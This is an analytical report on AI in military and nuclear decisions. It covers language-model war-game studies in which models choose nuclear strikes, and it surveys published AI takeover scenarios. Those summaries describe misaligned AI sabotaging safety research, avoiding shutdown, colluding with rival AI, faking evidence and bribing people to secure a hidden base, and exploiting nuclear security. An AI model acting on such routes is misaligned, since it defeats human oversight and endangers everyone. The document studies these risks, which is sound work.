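The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability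 to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A company that can withdraw or retrain its model has some power to stop a use it considers dangerous. The court treated that power as a threat to the military customer. If that view survives, suppliers will have good reason not to ask for limits at all.

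### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

The United States once led the international effort to set standards for military AI. In February 2023 the State Department published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed, though China and Russia have not. The first version repeated a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the State Department removed that passage from the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023.

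The declaration has no legal force and covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Countries that endorse it say they will test their systems throughout their working lives, have senior officials oversee those with the gravest consequences, keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and train staff to guard against automation bias. A country could follow all of these sensible practices while giving AI a larger role every year.

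American support for such texts has since weakened. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China was among them, although China's delegate spoke in favour of "human-centered" military AI.

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, though governments have held talks on a binding agreement for more than a decade. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Most participants favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully, such as those that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets or the area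 and time in which they operate. The negotiators work by consensus, so any one government can block the result. They had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement.

The large military powers are the main obstacle. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for further work towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against, though the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. China abstained. It says it would accept a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined these so narrowly that a drone with an off switch would be acceptable. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, indiscriminate, capable of teaching itself new behaviour, and impossible for anyone to control or stop after activation.

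Even a strong treaty from these talks would regulate only weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. An army in which AI did all the planning, supply and purchasing would fully comply as long as people approved every strike.

### Who may run the factories

None of these texts restricts the use of AI to produce weapons. A government could let an AI system manage its arms factories, order the materials and decide how many armed robots to build without breaking any promise described so far. The 2023 declaration might apply if the armed forces ran the system themselves, but they would be expected only to test and supervise it. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control is broad enough to include factories, but too vague for anyone to show that a factory had violated it.

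The omission is understandable, since people worry most about machines that kill, and factory robots are not weapons. But governments have limited conventional arsenals before, which indirectly restrains production. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of the largest warships, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. No treaty sets a comparable ceiling on military drones or robots. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and tightened those rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the rules are meant to slow a rival and do not limit what Americans may delegate to AI.

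The table sets each military function against the promises and rules that bear on it.

| Function | Promise or rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Lima statement (2024); commitment by the United States, Britain and France (2022); section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI in early warning and in advice to leaders |
| Individual strikes | Directive 3000.09; the 2023 declaration; the Shenzhen agreement, on Bessent's broadest wording | Autonomous weapons that pass American review, with no human approval of each target |
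| Campaign planning | The 2023 declaration's general practices; the Shenzhen agreement, if starting a campaign counts as "major" | AI that writes the plan and directs the campaign after a person approves it |
| Logistics | The 2023 declaration's general practices | Handing over the whole supply system |
| Weapons design | Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow for human judgement; legal review of new weapons | AI that does the designing |
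| Weapons production | No specific promise or rule | AI that runs the factories and decides how much to build |

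## Experiments on AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

Every launch pledge still allows AI to advise the person who decides. How much that matters depends on what AI systems recommend in a crisis and how readily people follow that advice. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately. Some have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in command of simulated states. Others have given people AI advice on small military tasks and counted how often they changed their minds.

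### Early war games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran war games in which a single language model played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The instructions said these actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

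The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played 30 games, ten each from a calm opening, an invasion and a cyberattack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions and 0.1–0.2% of those taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat. Because a game contained hundreds of actions, even GPT-3.5 averaged about one strike per game.

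The models had to write private reasoning before they acted. In one game GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, ordered a full nuclear attack on a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons, to remove the threat and "establish Red's dominance in the region". GPT-4-Base once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." This reasoning may not describe what produced the choice, but it is what a human would see if the model were an adviser.

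### Payne's crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts.

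At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed a lesser nuclear action to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

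In most of their written justifications, the models treated nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool. Claude wrote that limited use would show "that conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini threatened to attack population centres, writing "we either win together or perish together". Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

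GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other two models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the story of each crisis may explain part of the difference. Still, a government that had tested the model only without deadlines would have been misled about the advice it would give under time pressure.

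The one game without nuclear use matched GPT-5.2 against itself. It lasted 40 turns, during which one side slowly lost territory but never went beyond nuclear signalling. An adviser that behaved like this would be safe in that it avoided nuclear use, but it could also help a state to lose gradually.

### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

Payne's instructions gave the leaders temperaments and grievances, and some of the instructions said that an opportunity might not come again. Claude repeated that line as a reason to attack. The high rate of nuclear use might therefore be due more to how the game was set up than to the models.

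*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a test that supports this suspicion. AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

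League and Dawson did not replicate Payne's games exactly. They ran each version only a few times and let players describe their own moves, whereas Payne had supplied a menu. They acknowledge they can't tell which difference mattered. The rival explanation is that the models learned to escalate from their training text. Rivera and colleagues suggested this in 2024, reasoning that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down.

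If hawkish recommendations come from the training text, a government might get them whatever it asks for. If they come from the objective the system is given, the official who writes its instructions may determine much of its advice long before a crisis, perhaps without realising it.

### Models asked for a recommendation

Leaders are more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this simpler role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use it, to threaten nuclear force, or to use it. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about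 380,000 answers across all topics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These rates are measured per answer, while Payne's much higher figure is measured per game. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time at each of 31 independent decisions, about 45% of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.981³¹). This comparison is rough because decisions in a real crisis are not independent, but it shows how a small risk per answer grows when leaders keep asking for advice.

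The answers were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear responses. An official who asked only once could not detect this inconsistency.

The advice also depended on which state was asking. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the two have different doctrines. Whoever words the question also has some influence over the answer. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

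Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so their results can't show whether the models are more hawkish than a president's usual advisers.

### The same war game with human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared AI advice with human advice, though with older models and without nuclear options. They recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, each simulating whole teams of advisers.

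The game offered 21 possible actions over two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure. After a conciliatory first round, 65% of human teams became aggressive in the second, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The margins of error are wide because there were only 48 human teams.

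Adding the president's stated priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. Describing every simulated adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's behavior. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers asked for more argument. A leader who used such a system to hear a range of views might therefore get the same view from each adviser.

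### How people respond to AI advice

None of these games measures whether a person would follow the advice. Experiments on automation bias test this, but with tasks much more ordinary than a nuclear decision.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

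People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to produce more deference than low or high familiarity. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

A later experiment distinguished deferring to correct AI advice from deferring to wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials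 where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging for armed forces that train people to question machines. The adjustment matters because the civilians had identified only 52% of aircraft correctly in practice, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. But training did not help with the opposite mistake, as both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

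Both mistakes have killed people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. In 2003 errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

Cadets have less experience than generals, and identifying a drawing of an aircraft for course credit carries far lower stakes than deciding whether to destroy a city. The higher stakes could make a leader more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew warier of algorithms as decisions became more serious. A leader may also have experienced advisers and several sources of information.

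Other differences suggest that a president would defer more than the cadets did. The cadets could see the evidence for themselves, whereas a president can't inspect a missile launch on the other side of the world. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of automation research which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a warning system that had been right for ten years would be especially hard to overrule when it was wrong.

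### Formal and effective human control

A human in the loop has formal control over a decision because the machine needs that person's approval. Effective control also requires the person to be able to judge the advice and reject it when it is wrong. Rivera and colleagues warned that leaders could keep formal control but lose effective control if they came to rely on AI advisers and carried out their proposals with so little thought that the AI was in practice in charge.

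The launch pledges mainly protect formal human control. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. A president of one of these seven states who ordered a strike recommended by an AI system would not break the pledge, even if the warning was false and the system had left out the best response.

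Such omissions are hard to notice. When Jensen and colleagues let their models reject all five listed options, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. A president choosing from an AI-drafted list might also prefer an option that isn't on it, but would have little time to think of one.

AI could also shape the decision years earlier, through the war games planners use to test their plans. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game involving language models should inform doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin also lists the danger of "decision laundering", a term that would fit a machine's preference that reached the president as an established war plan. During the crisis itself, the volume of information alone could weaken leaders' judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need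 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots.

The pledges therefore set almost no limit on how much AI can shape a nuclear decision, since even the 2022 commitment does not define the human involvement it requires. Most people in the aircraft experiments resisted wrong advice, but they could look at the aircraft again. A leader whose warnings, options and forecasts all came from the same system would have little evidence to challenge it with.

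## The part nuclear launch plays in published takeover scenarios

Researchers and forecasters have written several scenarios in which people lose control of their societies to AI. If launch authority mattered much to a gradual takeover, an AI system would presumably obtain it in some of them. Four questions help test this. Who holds launch authority? Does anyone use nuclear weapons? Which step makes the AI impossible to beat? Would the outcome change if no AI system ever launched a nuclear weapon or ordered a launch, with or without permission?

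### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its five authors, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one ending, the leading American company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the company keeps racing and AI takes over.

The company is OpenBrain, a fictional firm that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal one of these models, Agent-2, and China's national AI project, DeepCent, remains only months behind. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. It aims to continue its research, gain influence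 and avoid shutdown, and it quietly sabotages safety work that might expose it.

Evidence of the sabotage emerges when an older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been deliberately spoiling the results. A whistleblower tells the press, and foreign governments demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

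Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. By December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and accumulates trust.

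In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to develop drones, hypersonic missiles and an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike", and promises weapons that can resist all of them. In Beijing, the Chinese systems make the same argument about the United States. American commanders are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop, but they do it under this pressure. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations do not apply. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there to build factories under Agent-5's instructions, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

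The American and Chinese systems have meanwhile secretly agreed to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty that would replace both countries' AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans make the switch, but Consensus-1 actually combines the goals of the two misaligned systems, and it now has no rival. For a while life is very good. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and people who no longer have useful work receive a luxurious basic income.

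By 2030 the robot economy has filled all the land except where people live. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

This story refers to nuclear forces at several points, but nobody fires a nuclear weapon, and it never mentions launch authority. In August 2027 American officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and diplomats wonder whether the two countries could avoid a nuclear war if it did. Fear of a first strike helps start the arms race of 2028. The arsenals of 2029 include new interceptors for intercontinental missiles and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

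The plot would not change if the American and Chinese leaders kept authority over nuclear launches for the rest of their lives. The fear of a first strike would still be plausible, because pledges to keep humans in control of launch decisions allow an AI-assisted strike on a human order, and nobody can verify compliance.

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The robot zones do not exist yet, but officials already depend on an AI adviser whose motives they cannot check. The factories and weapons come later and make that dependence permanent.

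### Scenarios without a decisive battle

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, influenced much of the later writing. It describes two problems that would probably overlap. The first is that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. An automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safer by hiding its failures. Companies and legislatures would drift in similar ways. People could correct the early cases, but eventually the whole system would become too complicated for them to steer.

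The second problem is that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, because that is a good way to gain influence, and they would behave well while people could still correct them. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together in a way that people could not recover from.

Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. Military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and any response they attempt depends on the same machines. This could also happen with nuclear orders. A president with undisputed launch authority still needs a communications system to transmit the order, and software could prevent a launch by failing to pass it on. The Lima statement of 2024 does not address that case. The broader 2022 commitment might, since it also covers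 execution.

Some readers took Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* to mean that AI could take over without any military force. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the post's phrasing encouraged this mistake. He argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by the time AI came into conflict with humanity. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second problem the post describes. But he expected people to lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. They disagreed about emphasis, and neither relied on nuclear weapons in his argument.

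In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explained why many systems might turn on people at once. He imagined a world in which AI runs factories and data centres, would fight any war, and does most of the policing of other AI. A single system that misbehaved would fail, because the others would stop or report it. Rebellion makes sense for each system only if it expects the rest to join in, as in a human coup. The arrangement can therefore look stable for years and then collapse quickly. His leading example of a trigger was a "hot war", which would give cover for strange behaviour and make it harder for people to intervene.

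*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that involves no AI rebellion. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, since employers could replace striking workers with machines. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

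Competition would drive the process. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not, and the winners could use their profits to influence politics. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. None of the six claims in the argument requires AI systems to conspire or win a war, so a launch pledge would not affect any of them.

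### Bases, coups and drone wars

Other authors do imagine a violent contest. In his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could defeat it, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argues that they would not have to be smarter than people, because there could be so many of them.

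Karnofsky's estimate uses a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Under this framework, training the first human-level system takes very roughly 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computers that trained the system could then run some 300 million copies for a year (10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁷)). Karnofsky himself gives a figure of "several hundred million", which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.

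The figure depends heavily on the ratio between the two costs, which nobody knew in 2022 because no such system existed. Hundreds of millions of new workers might also be hard to use quickly in jobs that require laboratories, factories or customers. But Karnofsky's argument would still hold with a much lower number, because the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

The main weakness of the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario would be that people could switch off their servers. The systems therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can operate computers and factories safely. They might bribe or threaten people into buying it for them, or take over a company's servers while faking evidence of normal work. From there they could develop bioweapons, build military robots or infiltrate other people's equipment. Karnofsky adds that a headquarters might acquire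 enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack it, as many small countries have. Nuclear weapons would be one way to do this, but his argument does not require them.

People could also use AI to seize power for themselves, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and coups often fail when too many refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with systems loyal to one person, or a developer might hide a secret loyalty in software that the armed forces later adopted.

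A coup of this kind could leave launch authority with a human throughout, and with the same human if the plotter were a sitting president. Everyone else would lose their power without any of the launch pledges being broken.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five stories in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone, sorted by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. Nuclear weapons do not appear in any of them.

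In the story about states, automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and begin to see one another as expendable. They guard their borders with fleets of tens of millions of drones, which only AI can coordinate. Leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into the fleets, so that any crossing triggers an immediate counterattack. Each counterattack is too strong and crosses another red line. Leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home, and the fighting spreads into a world war that the machines continue even as the populations die.

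The story about companies also involves robot fleets. Robotics firms mine and manufacture everything they need to build more robots, and their employees become more loyal to them than to their governments. After one firm attacks a foreign country's drone bases without permission, its own government sends in troops, and similar conflicts break out around the world. Another company releases a pathogen, planning to bargain with its private stock of vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

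In the story about an AI system's own intentions, a program that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI. The two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people accept them as a government, others refuse, and the systems' supporters win the resulting war. The systems later build an economy that does not need people and use the survivors as raw material.

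| Scenario | Who holds launch authority? | Does anyone use nuclear weapons? | What makes the AI unbeatable? | Would it survive kept launch pledges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Not stated; leaders keep nominal command of their forces | No | Automated institutions stop obeying people | Yes |
| Karnofsky | The argument does not depend on it | Not required | A base that people cannot shut down | Yes |
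| *AI 2027*, race ending | Not stated | No, though both countries build new missiles and interceptors | Officials' dependence on Agent-5, followed by the robot zones | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The argument does not depend on it | Not required | People lose their economic and political leverage | Yes |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Possibly the plotter | Not required | Armed forces that obey one person or a small group | Yes |
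| Critch and Tsimerman, war between states | Not stated | Not mentioned | Nobody can stop the automated counterattacks | Yes, as written |
| Critch and Tsimerman, war with companies | Not stated | Not mentioned | No AI takes over; a company releases a pathogen | Yes |
| Critch and Tsimerman, AI with its own goals | Not stated | Not mentioned | Control of the internet and many robots, with human allies | Yes |

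### Why authors leave nuclear launch out

The simplest explanation is that people give AI control of nearly everything else without a struggle. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy because the company wants to beat China, and generals deploy the model because they fear falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to delegate decisions for fear of losing customers. Nuclear launch is the military function leaders are most reluctant to delegate, and a scenario writer can leave it with them without changing the plot.

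The need for secrecy also gives an AI system a reason to avoid nuclear threats. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that a system designed to do harm would be very unlikely to use weapons against people unless everything else had failed, because armed force is hard to hide and would give people a reason to organise. Agent-5 avoids a coup for similar reasons. Threatening a city with a nuclear weapon would reveal the system's aims to the whole world while people could still cut its power.

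A nuclear war would also destroy things that AI needs. Its computers need steady electricity, and replacing them requires chips from a few very complex factories. This argument is not explicit in the scenarios, but it fits their plots. The social media program in Critch and Tsimerman's story worries that a disaster might kill the people who supply its electricity. Consensus-1 kills with pathogens, which leave factories and solar panels intact.

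This last reason is strongest for an all-out war early in a takeover, while AI still relies on human industry. It is much weaker for a few strikes on remote military targets, or once robots can rebuild what a war destroys. An AI system might also accept heavy damage if it expected to control more of what remained. Christiano suggests that influence-seeking systems could come to care more about their position after a catastrophe than about cooperating with existing institutions.

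In comments on one published takeover scenario, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to prevent one. Wei Dai replied that they might still gain by causing one, for example if they expected people to coordinate and take back control otherwise. Ngo's reasoning probably applies to an AI system that is winning, while Dai's might apply better to one that fears shutdown. Nuclear use is therefore more likely in a takeover that goes badly for the AI than in the smooth successes that most published scenarios describe.

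### Where nuclear weapons could still matter

Launch pledges would matter most if states automated their nuclear responses. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, leaders program red lines only into drones, but a government that feared a surprise attack might extend the same rules to nuclear missiles. Keeping the pledge would rule that out, and could prevent an accidental exchange of drone strikes from becoming a nuclear war within minutes.

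It would not make their story safe, however. An all-out war between major powers would involve nuclear-armed states, yet oddly nobody in the story considers using those weapons. A leader whose country was being overrun by drones would have a strong reason to.

AI could also provoke people into launching. Agent-5 exaggerates the danger of a Chinese first strike to get weapons contracts and more autonomy. If an AI deceived a frightened president in the same way during a crisis, the president might order a pre-emptive attack without breaking any pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine a similar deception on a larger scale, in which an AI system sets governments against each other and remains undetected while they weaken themselves.

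A nuclear war between human governments could help an AI takeover even if no AI system had planned it. In Christiano's account, AI systems hold back partly because people and other machines can still punish them. The war would destroy much of that ability to punish, at least in the countries involved. It might also destroy the data centres, so whether AI gained from the war would depend on what survived and who controlled it.

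The remaining possibility is that AI uses nuclear weapons without anyone's permission. Pistono and Yampolskiy consider open force a last resort, but they think a capable system could easily exploit security flaws in nuclear storage sites and their staff. They cite an estimate of 10,144 nuclear weapons worldwide, many of them in ageing and underfunded facilities, and a series of American scandals. In one, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into a Tennessee site that stores weapons-grade uranium. In another, the Air Force suspended missile officers for cheating on tests.

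These incidents show careless security, but they are poor evidence that an intruder could set off a weapon. The protesters reached only the outside of a uranium store, and the officers who cheated could not have launched a missile without valid codes. An AI system would need to obtain the codes and get a message accepted, or move a weapon and defeat its locks. A system with very strong hacking skills and human accomplices may be able to do this, but it is harder than Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest. Governments can make it harder still by improving security, which pledges about delegation do not require.

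### How much the agreement between authors is worth

Six groups of authors have each concluded that AI could take over without launching nuclear weapons, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they know one another's work. Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano's post for more detail and thanks Shulman, who had debated robot armies with Christiano three years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano and an essay by Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*. Critch and Tsimerman list both *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* as related work. If the earliest of these writers overlooked a reason why nuclear weapons would matter, the others could easily have repeated the mistake.

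The writers also chose their endings before they could know whether the steps were realistic. Critch and Tsimerman wrote to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, so they had no reason to include stories in which it tries and fails. The *AI 2027* team wrote a second ending, but says its race ending seemed most plausible and that its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸). Christiano acknowledged in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and in 2023 he put the probability of the broader failures he was describing at "tens of percent". The *AI 2027* team has said that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI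 to arrive, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

A single workable route to takeover without launch authority would disprove the claim that AI needs that authority, even if each published scenario is unlikely. The scenarios describe several possible routes, but a scenario in which every general trusts the AI does not show that real generals would.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios especially underestimate how people would react. He focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on a 2025 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights build up until society collapses. In both, he argues, each problem makes the others worse and almost nothing counteracts them. Past technologies provoked strikes, political movements and changes in public mood, and he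 expects AI to do the same. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from one part of society could defeat resistance in another. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, but says states that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. *AI 2027* includes protests, a leak, hearings in Congress and foreign demands for a pause. Resistance fails in all three, and Jedlička is right that the authors give much less thought to how it might succeed.

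If he is right about the amount of conflict, nuclear weapons could matter more than these scenarios suggest. A government might threaten war to stop a rival's AI-run economy from pulling further ahead, and so might a faction that had seized part of an arsenal during a civil conflict. Pledges to keep AI out of launch decisions would restrain neither, because people would be making the threats.

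## What drones and automated targeting have achieved in recent wars

Several published takeover scenarios depend on robot armies that do not exist yet. The nearest thing to evidence about them comes from Ukraine, where drones now cause most of the casualties on both sides, and from the Middle East, where Israel and the United States have used AI to find targets faster than people could. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in these wars, so they give some idea of what AI and cheap machines can achieve with conventional force.

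### Drone output and territory in Ukraine

The most common weapon at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Most carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. They cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, and Ukraine's output of them rose from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about three million in 2025.

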